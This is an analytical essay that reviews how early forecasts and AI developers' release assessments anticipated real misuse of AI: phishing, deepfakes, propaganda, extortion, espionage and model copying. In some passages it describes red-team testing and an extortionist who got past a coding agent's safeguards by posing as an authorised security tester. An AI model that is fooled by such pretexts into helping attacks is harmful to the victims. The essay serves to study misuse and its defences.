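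Newer models still have trouble with practical decisions. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), five AI agents read real laboratory records and chose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it. This is a company's own test with only 20 tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) makes the related point that tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work.

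Active Site's tasks also differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. The participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, so a lone novice would face greater obstacles. But real attackers could work as a group, with more time and some training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues say that their trial does not show the worst case.

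Developers have trouble running laboratory trials before a release. Active Site's eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Written exercises are much quicker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or a competitor's model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company says the study is not statistically significant. Its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Written exercises measure the part of the work where models help most, so a developer that relies on them will probably overestimate how much its model would help in practice. That error may be tolerable when the possible harm is so great.

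### What the forecasters concluded about risk

The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as in the first study. It includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so it covers more than misuse.

That is surprising because, by the time of the second study, o3 had already reached the level that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a certain event happens, can give that event at most a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5) and should move to 1.5% once it happens. The second study used a different panel, and group medians need not be consistent in the way one person's estimates should be. But if its members agreed with the first panel about what that test result meant for the risk, their median should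 have been much higher.

The second panel's answers to another question suggest that it did not agree with the first. Parry and colleagues asked its members to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, and even a 50% success rate raised it only to 1.3%. The first panel had given a higher estimate, 1.5%, for a model that merely did well on a written test. Perhaps it assumed that any model able to pass such a test would also help greatly with practical work. If so, the trial is a reason to trust the 1.5% less.

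After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change seems reasonable, because the trial was imprecise and did not measure how many people want to cause an outbreak.

The forecasters made a larger change to their predictions for future trials. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it repeated the trial in 2030. They agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of the forecasts between 6% and 7.5%, but they had seen one another's earlier answers. Lugar's experts also agreed closely about nuclear proliferation, and their ten-year forecast was wrong.

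The 7% forecast may be an overcorrection. The panel had just overestimated one generation of models and may now be underestimating the next, as the first panel underestimated models on the written test. The forecast would be reasonable if the novices had failed mainly for lack of manual skill, which a better model would do little to change. But the panel made it before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often bad advice caused the failures.

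The wider pattern also rests on limited evidence, with one or two test milestones and a single trial, forecast by different panels. The overestimate of the trial's effect may have little to do with AI, since Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments generally. The tendency to underestimate models' test scores has more support, because Parry and colleagues note that scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations elsewhere too.

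## How did the early forecasts of AI misuse turn out?

Forecasts published between 2018 and early 2023 included most of the kinds of AI misuse that are familiar in late 2026, such as tailored phishing, voice cloning for fraud and automated hacking. They were much less accurate about which kinds would become common, and when. They focused mainly on political disinformation and spectacular attacks, with little on spam or sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images and videos of real people). Such deepfakes were already spreading when the first of these forecasts appeared.

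Because people who misuse AI often hide it, any verdict on these forecasts has to rest on publicly known cases.

### Nineteen scenarios from 2018

The earliest broad forecast of AI misuse was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included people from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and a security company. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. The paper considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years.

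They set out 19 scenarios:

- Eight were digital: phishing tailored to each victim, automated discovery of software flaws, more capable automated hacking, floods of human-like traffic that overwhelm a website, automation of criminals' routine work, selection of victims by their likely wealth, attacks on AI systems themselves, and copying a company's model by questioning it repeatedly.
- Five were physical: terrorist use of commercial drones or autonomous vehicles, tools that give unskilled attackers expert abilities, attacks in which one person controls many weapons, co-ordinated swarms of robots, and attacks launched from far away or long in advance.
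- Six were political: automated state surveillance, fake video and audio of leaders, disinformation tailored to individual voters, automated searches for influential people to target, floods of false or distracting information, and manipulation of what online platforms show their users.

Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and did not rank their scenarios, which they said were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". They wrote that some might not be technically possible within five years, or might not happen even if they were possible, and that others were already happening on a small scale. The list can therefore be scored only on which threats it named.

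The authors expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from cyberattacks. They also singled out voice cloning, which a start-up called Lyrebird was about to sell as a service, as "ripe for potential criminal applications". That prediction was specific enough to test, and it proved right. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had imitated an executive's voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy company.

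The closest thing to a dated forecast in the report by Brundage and colleagues was a 2017 survey by Cylance, in which 62% of respondents at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Cylance sold AI-based security software, so it had a reason to publicise the danger. Nobody can say whether the 62% were right. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they pointed out that investigators may be unable to tell an AI-written phishing message from a human one.

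None of the 19 scenarios involves help with making a biological or chemical weapon, although developers now treat this as one of the main risks to test for before release.

### A ranking of AI crimes

In February 2019, University College London invited 14 academics, 10 people from government, defence and the police, and seven from business to a two-day workshop to rank crimes involving AI. They looked up to 15 years ahead, so a crime on their list that has not happened yet could still happen by 2034.

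The organisers had gathered examples of crimes from research, news reports and fiction. Small groups of delegates then rated each crime on how much harm it would do, how much the criminal would profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. Profit included goals other than money, such as spreading terror.

For each dimension, a group arranged the crimes on a grid of 16 squares, with four squares in the middle column and only one at each end. This saved time, because delegates had to agree on the extreme cases but not on the exact order of those in the middle. It also made every rating relative, so a crime rated most achievable might still have been unlikely.

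The organisers averaged the groups' ratings, put the four dimensions on a common scale and combined them:

threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + profit)

Each crime was ranked by the lower of its two sums, so it needed high scores on both to rank highly. For example, a crime with sums of 2 and −1 would rank below one with 0.5 on both. Like the British ecologists' scores, the ranking combines likelihood with damage, so if a high-ranked crime never happens, ranking it highly was not necessarily a mistake.

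Six crimes ranked in the top group: audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation ranked first, and forged art and music ranked last. UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) urged policymakers to act before new "crime harvests" occurred.

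The delegates tended to rate crimes against single victims lower than crimes that could affect many people at once. They rated AI-assisted stalking as low in harm because they thought it could not be done at any meaningful scale, though they recognised that it could be extremely damaging to the victim.

The organisers acknowledged that current events had influenced the ranking, especially worries about election interference and disinformation. One of these events came during the workshop, when news broke that OpenAI was withholding a text generator because of possible misuse. This seemed to confirm that AI-written fake news was achievable.

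### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not come

The text generator was GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions one at a time. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), came out in February 2019. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

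OpenAI used the delay to look for misuse. It divided possible attackers into three tiers: curious or ideologically motivated people with few skills, programmers who could build a malicious tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. It then watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no direct misuse there. The discussions had declined by May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning.

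This evidence is decent for the first two tiers but poor for the third, because state hackers do not plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

GPT-2 could write text that people found credible, despite the lack of visible misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had it continue a real *New York Times* article and kept the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers rated the best output of the two largest versions about as credible as real *Times* articles. Like the secret biological plant that a red team built for the US Defense Department, the study showed that something could be done but gave little evidence of how many people would do it.

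OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. It has the same base-rate problem as plant screening. If one post in 100 came from GPT-2, and the detector correctly classified 95% of GPT-2 posts and 95% of human posts, only 16% of the posts it flagged would be from GPT-2.

Withholding GPT-2 could not have worked for much longer, because outsiders had begun to reproduce it. One group published a similar model partly to show that it could be done.

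The original fear about GPT-2 itself looks like a false alarm, at least as far as anyone outside intelligence agencies can tell. But Solaiman and colleagues also made a more useful prediction. They noted that it was still difficult to get convincing messages from the model without close human supervision, and warned that an easy-to-use interface could put misuse within reach of unskilled people. They called this "a substantial threat" but said it was hard to predict when it might occur. They were right about what to watch for, since ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later, in November 2022.

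### What OpenAI prepared for and what it met

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an online service. Every request passed through OpenAI's own computers, so the company could compare the misuse it had feared with what people actually did. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of roughly the first two years.

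OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems mainly around the misuse it expected, such as people using GPT-3 to generate misleading political content and Codex, its programming model, to generate malware. It went on to stop "hundreds of actors" attempting a much wider range of misuse. It gave two examples that had featured less prominently in its risk assessment, which were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

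OpenAI says that it failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and anticipated others but did not expect them to be so common. It does not say which group the spam and the role-play belong to. But the GPT-2 study had mentioned both risks, or something close to them. It listed web spam tools among the things mid-level attackers were likely to build. It also mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls had provoked into posting offensive messages. OpenAI's main error therefore seems to have been giving these risks too little emphasis.

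OpenAI correctly identified political disinformation as a threat but guessed wrong about its form, and this error affected its safeguards. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI expected long text to be the danger and capped how much GPT-3 could write at a time. It later tested longer output in a pilot study and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. By 2022 it suspected that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

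The company also reported that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It found that existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw. Some tests overlooked kinds of output, such as erotic text, that turned out to be correlated with misuse.

The review gives no figures for each kind of misuse, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate or tell by how much spam outnumbered political content. It also covers only the people OpenAI caught. A spammer who sends thousands of similar requests is easier to notice than a careful propagandist, so disinformation may have been more common than the company realised. OpenAI also vetted GPT-3's early users and reviewed their projects, which may have kept out some of the people it feared most.

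### Disinformation again

Although other kinds of misuse had surprised OpenAI, it kept studying propaganda. In October 2021, OpenAI and researchers from Georgetown and Stanford had convened 30 experts on AI, disinformation and policy. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) built on those discussions. It covered only text because researchers had studied generated text less than fake images and video, readers find it especially hard to recognise as artificial, and access to text generators was spreading quickly.

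They described seven possible changes:

- more people and groups would spread propaganda;
- firms that produce propaganda for hire would become more important;
- campaigns would grow;
- existing tactics would become cheaper;
- new tactics would appear, such as chatbots that talk to people one at a time;
- messages would become more persuasive;
- propaganda would become harder to discover, because campaigns would no longer give themselves away by copying and pasting the same text.

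Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident only in their broadest claim, that language models would be useful for influence operations, and said it was unclear exactly how they would be used. The broad claim was right. Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly closed the accounts of propagandists with links to Russia, China, Iran and other countries who were using its models to write posts and comments. Most of the campaigns it described had reached few people, so the forecast that propaganda would become cheaper to produce has held up better than any suggestion that it would become more influential.

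The forecast that language models would make propaganda campaigns harder to discover was only half right. A model can keep rewording a message, which defeats searches for copied text. But propagandists who use a company's online service leave a record of their requests with that company, and OpenAI found campaigns partly by examining how people used its models. This method doesn't work when propagandists run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the company has no record of their requests.

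Forecasts like this can become outdated quickly. One of the report's "critical unknowns" was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available. When the report came out in January 2023, ChatGPT had already been available for over a month.

### How the threats turned out

The next table covers some of the threats with the clearest records. "At scale" means that many people have committed the misuse or suffered from it, not just that someone has shown it to be possible.

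| Threat | In the 2018 scenarios? | UCL ranking | At scale by late 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | Yes | High | Yes | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all reported hackers using models to write phishing messages |
| Voice and video impersonation | Yes | Highest | Yes | In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues |
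| AI-written disinformation | Yes | High | Yes, but its influence is unclear | OpenAI has closed many propagandists' accounts, most with small audiences |
| Large-scale blackmail | No | High | Partly | Criminals extort people with fake sexual images, but automated searches for victims' secrets are not known to be common |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Yes | High | No | Attackers who use vehicles still drive them |
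| Disruption of AI-controlled systems | Yes | High | No | Researchers have demonstrated attacks, but no large public breakdown is known |
| Automated hacking | Yes | Medium | Yes, recently | Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI |
| Autonomous drone attacks | Yes | Medium | Only in war | Russia and Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves to a target; terrorists mostly fly theirs by hand |
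| Fake reviews and spam | No | Low (reviews only) | Yes | OpenAI met medical spam, and a US ban on fake reviews in 2024 expressly covered AI-written ones |
| Forged art and music | No | Lowest | Partly | In 2024 US prosecutors charged a man with earning over $10 million from fake streams of AI-made songs |
| Burglar robots | No | Low | No | No cases are known |
| Automated state surveillance | Yes | Not listed | Yes | China has used it to police Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
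| Sexual deepfakes | One paragraph, outside the scenarios | Not listed | Yes | They made up almost all deepfake videos online by 2019 |

Of UCL's six top-ranked crimes, three have occurred at scale, one in part and two not at all. The delegates deserve credit for ranking impersonation first, years before convincing fakes were easy to make. But they also put crimes using driverless vehicles in the top group, and ranked automated hacking, which led Anthropic to hold back a model in 2026, only in the middle. Fake reviews were in the bottom group and are now common. Delegates knew that people were already writing fake reviews by hand, and ranked them low because each campaign would do little damage. Any one campaign may still do little damage, but the ranking is little help in estimating how many campaigns a review site will face.

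Of the misuses forecast, physical attacks using AI have been the slowest to appear. Drones and vehicles were familiar weapons by 2018, and forecasters reasonably expected AI to make them more dangerous. But terrorists have had little need for AI, because driving a truck into a crowd takes no technical skill. An attacker did this in New Orleans in January 2025, killing 14 people. UCL's delegates recognised that overriding a driverless car's safety systems would be harder than driving an ordinary car, but still rated such attacks as highly achievable. Armies were the first to use autonomous weapons. They have the engineers and money to develop them, and they need weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their radio signals.

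The timing of the forecasts was generally poor. The five years that Brundage and colleagues had in mind ended in February 2023. By then sexual deepfakes and state surveillance were widespread, but most of the other threats marked "yes" in the table became common only later, once capable models were cheap and easy to use. Experts in the previous section made the opposite error, expecting models to pass a virology test years later than they did. Both errors are possible because criminals can take years to adopt a capability that arrives early. Brundage and colleagues claimed only that the technology was plausible, so the delay counts less against the text of their 2018 report than against a common reading of it, that attacks would happen within five years.

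### The threat that was already there

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Others soon copied the technique, and someone released an app that made it easier. Reddit banned the main forum in February 2018, the month Brundage and colleagues published their report.

Brundage and colleagues had noticed the face-swapped pornographic videos. They devote one paragraph of their roughly 100-page report to them, in a passage about what media platforms can do. They describe the videos as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see, and as an example of how platforms can slow the spread of a harmful tool. They do not discuss the women whose faces were used. They also point out that the forums clearly labelled the videos as fictitious. Such a label can help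 prevent deception, but it does little for a woman whose face appears in pornography without her consent.

The report's structure may have contributed to this. It sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and sexual humiliation of a private person fits none of these well. The subject was still within the report's scope, because it defined malicious use broadly enough to include harm to individuals.

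UCL's workshop took place more than a year after the first deepfake videos appeared. Its press release put deepfakes in the headline, but the examples behind the top ranking were about fraud and politics: criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money, callers talking their way into secure systems, and fake footage of public figures. Sexual deepfakes had no category of their own. The delegates gave more weight to threats that affect many people at once, which probably counted against sexual deepfakes because each video usually has one victim. The harm grew because large numbers of people each made a few images.

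The GPT-2 study came closest to predicting how this would happen, though it was about text. Solaiman and colleagues used the face-swapping app as an example of how an easy interface can let people with no particular skill misuse a technology.

Later in 2019 Deeptrace, a company that built tools to detect fake media, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as about seven months earlier. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the people shown in the pornographic ones were women. Political deepfakes, which had dominated public discussion, were a tiny share. Schools in several countries have since dealt with pupils making fake nude images of classmates. In *How AI is transforming crime*, Weinfass reports that speakers at a UCL crime science conference listed child sexual exploitation among the crimes that generative AI is already changing. Neither the 2018 scenarios nor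 the 2019 ranking had included child sexual exploitation.

### Does it matter that the threats were named?

By a generous standard, these forecasts succeeded, because researchers had described nearly every kind of misuse in the table before it became common, including a paragraph on sexual deepfakes. This is a respectable result for work done before ChatGPT, and in some cases before GPT-2, and the early warning about voice cloning was better still.

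But many of the misuses were easy to predict because similar things were already happening. By 2018, criminals were sending phishing messages, automated accounts had spread political messages during the 2016 US election, the Islamic State had attacked from the air with hobby drones, and China was expanding its surveillance. Brundage and colleagues had only to predict that AI would make such things cheaper. Their forecasts of voice cloning and automated hacking are more impressive, because in those cases they knew only of commercial plans and laboratory demonstrations.

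The forecasts were also not fully independent. Miles Brundage led the 2018 report, co-wrote the GPT-2 study, was the first-listed author of OpenAI's 2022 review and attended the workshop behind the 2023 report. UCL's organisers also drew on the 2018 report. Warnings about disinformation appeared in all the forecasts partly because the same people were repeating a view they already held.

A developer also needs to know which threats to prepare for first, and the forecasts were a poor guide to that. OpenAI worked from a list that ranked political content and malware highest, and then had to rebuild its defences around the misuse it found. A developer who used the 2018 scenarios to plan safeguards for an image generator would have thought first about fake speeches by politicians.

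OpenAI may have been sensible to prepare for political propaganda, even if it then spent most of its time on spam. Propaganda campaigns may be rarer, but one that swung an election could do more harm than thousands of advertisements for useless pills. OpenAI's preparations may also have kept propagandists away, which would partly explain their absence from the record.

This defence does not cover the caps on text length, which did little even though OpenAI had designed them with disinformation in mind. Nor does it explain the neglect of sexual deepfakes, which were common and seriously harmful to the people they depicted. Forecasters in 2018 did not need to predict that misuse, because most people making deepfakes were already making sexual ones.

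## Did release assessments name the misuse that followed?

In the best-documented cases, developers had named the kind of misuse that later came to light, and often the kind of person who would be responsible. They seldom said how much misuse to expect, and they did not always add safeguards against the misuse they had named. In the worst failure, people mass-produced sexual images with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after outside groups had publicly warned about its image tool.

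Release assessments are a more direct test of foresight than the broad forecasts of 2018 to 2023, because each is dated, covers particular models and comes from the company that decides whether to release them.

### What a release assessment contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports automated tests in which each model received tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, on subjects such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and influence operations, and an automatic grader judged the answers. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.4% of these requests, or 98.8% with extra safeguards. It refused only 0.07% of innocent requests on sensitive subjects. These results come from test prompts, so they may not hold for real users.

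Other automated tests measure what a model can do, for example by giving it hacking challenges with known solutions. Anthropic ran its tests on several versions of each model, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it.

Expert red teams look for dangers that fixed tests don't cover. OpenAI began recruiting specialists to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. For GPT-4o, the company used over 100 outsiders who spoke 45 languages between them. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes how OpenAI turned the risks they identified into structured measurements.

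The third part is the uplift trial. The Claude 4 card lists only one, on acquiring biological weapons.

At Anthropic, one team wrote up the dangerous capabilities it had found, and a second team criticised its report. The chief executive and another senior official made the final decision. They released Opus 4 with stricter protections than earlier models because they could not rule out that it would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

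These assessments cover what a model can do or will do when asked. OpenAI wrote that its red team on weapons had not set out to assess how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for weapons. Readers can therefore check whether a system card identified the right kind of misuse and its likely users, but the card often contains no forecast of how much misuse to expect.

### GPT-4, propaganda and phishing

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023. The company's red team had found that the model could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. The security experts found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them, and that it could write realistic phishing messages for an attacker who already knew enough about the target.

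OpenAI later reported both kinds of misuse. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups, which had used AI models for research, translation, coding help and drafting phishing messages. In May 2024, OpenAI described five propaganda campaigns that had used its models, none of which seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

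The GPT-4 system card did well at naming the kinds of misuse that followed. Its judgement that GPT-4's hacking ability was modest also held up, since OpenAI said the five groups had gained little beyond what existing tools offered. The card was vaguer about who would misuse the model, referring mostly to "bad actors", though the red team did test text that favoured autocratic governments. It did not estimate the scale of misuse. The finding about propaganda concerned the quality of the text, so the campaigns' small audiences neither confirm nor contradict it. OpenAI's threat reports tend to describe misuse of its services as a whole, so readers can seldom tell whether a case involved GPT-4.

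The title of the card's section on weapons mentions conventional weapons, but OpenAI tested only for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical ones. It discussed conventional weapons only in a footnote, with small arms as the example. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand.

OpenAI acknowledged that its approach probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", which helps explain such gaps. It had chosen areas to test partly by looking at problems with earlier AI systems, and its experts were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The larger and more international group that tested GPT-4o may have corrected some of that bias, but experts recruited for a red team will still know most about the threats their fields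 already study.

### Claude 4, extortion and espionage

In August 2025, three months after releasing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code chose which data to take and helped set the ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000.

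Anthropic had described very similar misuse, and who was likely to commit it, in the May card. One of its two main concerns at the lower of two danger levels was that unskilled criminals would carry out many more small attacks, and it mentioned ransomware as an example of a risk short of catastrophe.

But Anthropic had also concluded that the models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". A conclusion about catastrophic risk was of little use to the 17 organisations in the extortion case, but the case does not refute it. Even if all 17 demands had been for $500,000, they would have totalled $8.5 million, while the card puts the direct cost of cyberattacks on large companies at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

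The verdict also affected how well Anthropic prepared. Its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability, so no test result could automatically trigger stronger protections. The new safeguards on Opus 4 focused on biology. Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of extortion only after finding the case.

The test results may have been more reassuring than they should have been. Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web application challenges, one of the two medium ones and neither of the hard ones. Those results suggest a limited ability to attack well-defended organisations, but a criminal can look for ones with weak defences. In separate tests of harmful coding requests, the models scored close to 100% for safety once Anthropic had added its safeguards, but the extortionist claimed to be an authorised security tester. Anthropic had found a related weakness before release,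 as most of the remaining harmful answers in its basic tests came from requests whose harmful purpose was subtle.

Anthropic kept studying the models after release. In July, its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that AI models were approaching human-level ability to attack computer systems in some scenarios. In August, its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 again included tests of malicious coding. The company knew of this danger but had underestimated how soon criminals would make serious use of the models.

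Within weeks, in mid-September, Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

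The May card also covered state attackers, under the higher danger level. Anthropic thought the most likely route to that level was a model with expert skills, such as finding new flaws, that would let a poorly resourced state operate as well as the most capable ones. A state-sponsored group later used models that Anthropic had placed below that level, and gained mostly speed and labour from them. Anthropic wrote that it had predicted capabilities would keep growing, but that "how quickly they have done so at scale" stood out. On the four levels of foresight, Anthropic had named the threat but misjudged the timing.

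The August report also describes a misuse that tests of harmful requests would probably miss. North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for their government's weapons programmes. They mostly asked for ordinary programming help, which was harmful because of who they were and where their wages went. The Claude 4 card has no section on this kind of fraud.

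### Grok and a warning from outside

By mid-August 2025 xAI had launched Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content, and it does not appear to have published a system card for the tool first. Outsiders forecast the misuse instead. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter from a group of non-profit organisations dated 14 August, asked American authorities to investigate the tool's role in producing intimate images of people without their consent. RAINN, an American organisation that fights sexual violence, made its prediction in the headline *Grok’s “Spicy” AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

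In late December and early January, news organisations reported that Grok had generated and publicly posted millions of sexual deepfakes of real people, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Many of the images targeted women and children. Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that at one point users could make more than 6,000 images an hour.

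The outside groups correctly anticipated the kind of misuse and the company involved, though they wrote after the tool's launch and focused mainly on the Spicy mode. They didn't need unusual foresight, since sexual deepfakes were already widespread and xAI was advertising a sexual mode.

In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched Grok's image generator without proper safeguards or enough consideration of the harm to privacy. It is unclear from public documents whether xAI missed the risk or saw it and went ahead. A company filing quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* acknowledged that the more permissive modes could produce "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", but the filing came after the scandal had made the risk obvious.

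The next table compares the four cases.

| Assessment | Later misuse | Kind named? | Likely users named? | Scale foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 card, 2023 | Propaganda and phishing | Yes | Vaguely | No estimate |
| Claude 4 card, 2025 | Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Yes | Yes | In general terms, but not how soon |
| Claude 4 card, 2025 | Espionage against about 30 targets | Yes | Yes | In general terms, but not how soon |
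| No known card for Grok's image tool | Millions of sexual deepfakes | By outsiders | Not specifically | No |

These cases became known because they were large or notorious, so the table cannot show how release assessments perform on average.

### Seven areas of misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a wider sample of operations, across seven areas, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found.

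The table below compares the seven areas with the testing described in the Claude 4 card. The comparison is rough because many of the cases involved later models, which have their own cards.

| Area | Coverage in the May 2025 card | Examples reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A dedicated set of tests | Espionage, data theft, extortion |
| Biological misuse | Tests, expert red teams and an uplift trial | Research that could also help a weapons programme |
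| Influence operations | Some of the harmful test requests | Fake news sites and fake social media accounts |
| Scams and fraud | Mentioned as a misuse of computer-using agents | A network of deceptive dating apps |
| Surveillance | Mentioned in the same passage | Software and dossiers for state agencies |
| Conventional weapons | Test requests about "deadly weapons" | Software for rockets, drones and targeting |
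| Copying of models | No section | Large-scale copying by Chinese AI companies |

Anthropic had mentioned six of the seven areas in some form, but only two, cyber operations and biology, had their own capability tests. The card therefore covered 86% of the areas if a mention counts as foresight, or 29% if only a dedicated test does. Neither figure is comparable to the coverage of the British species list, because a heading such as "surveillance" could include many different misuses.

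In November 2025 Anthropic predicted that many more attackers would adopt the techniques of the Chinese group in the espionage case. It later found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, working the same way, and said that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This weakens a distinction in the May 2025 card, which treated unskilled criminals and capable states as largely separate dangers.

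The biology cases involved unexpected users. Anthropic had designed its main safeguards to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but the five cases it published involve working scientists, some of them at institutions with military links. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In two cases the scientists were redesigning toxins with largely medical aims, and the classifier mostly let them continue, as Anthropic had intended. The safeguards may have deterred novices, or few novices may have tried. The pattern resembles the anthrax letters of 2001, when forecasters had anticipated the weapon but mostly focused on the wrong people, although nobody has shown that the scientists in Anthropic's cases were working on a weapon.

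Tests are harder to design for surveillance. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications across all the country's mobile networks. Claude helped write the software but did not analyse the dossiers on the people being watched. Much of the skill needed to build such a system is also needed for a legitimate telephone or database system, so a test of ability would mostly measure how well the model programs. The harm depends on the customer, whom a developer can't observe before release.

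Anthropic says that conventional weapons cases are a new category since November 2025. It describes three operations in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where a group built guidance software for a rocket and test-fired it, apparently without success. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. As with extortion, the specific safeguard came after the cases. Anthropic had only recently launched classifiers for this area, and it developed new tests of weapons engineering alongside the September report.

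Copying a model means collecting its answers in bulk to train another one. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba alone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling this misuse, because the copies compete with its products. It also argues that copying is a safety risk, because a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Release tests that examine one answer at a time could not reveal this misuse, because most requests look like normal work when viewed individually.

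The dating apps created the same difficulty. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. Anthropic had found a romance scam service in 2025 and says that the newer operation used no new technique but was much larger.

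In 2018, Brundage and colleagues included state surveillance, swarms of robots and the copying of models among their 19 scenarios. Developers therefore had early warning of most of the areas they later tested least. They seem to have chosen what to test by how bad the worst imaginable outcome was and how easily someone could write an exam for it. Recent practice still follows this pattern, at least in published summaries. Anthropic's published results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, begin with protections against chemical and biological misuse.

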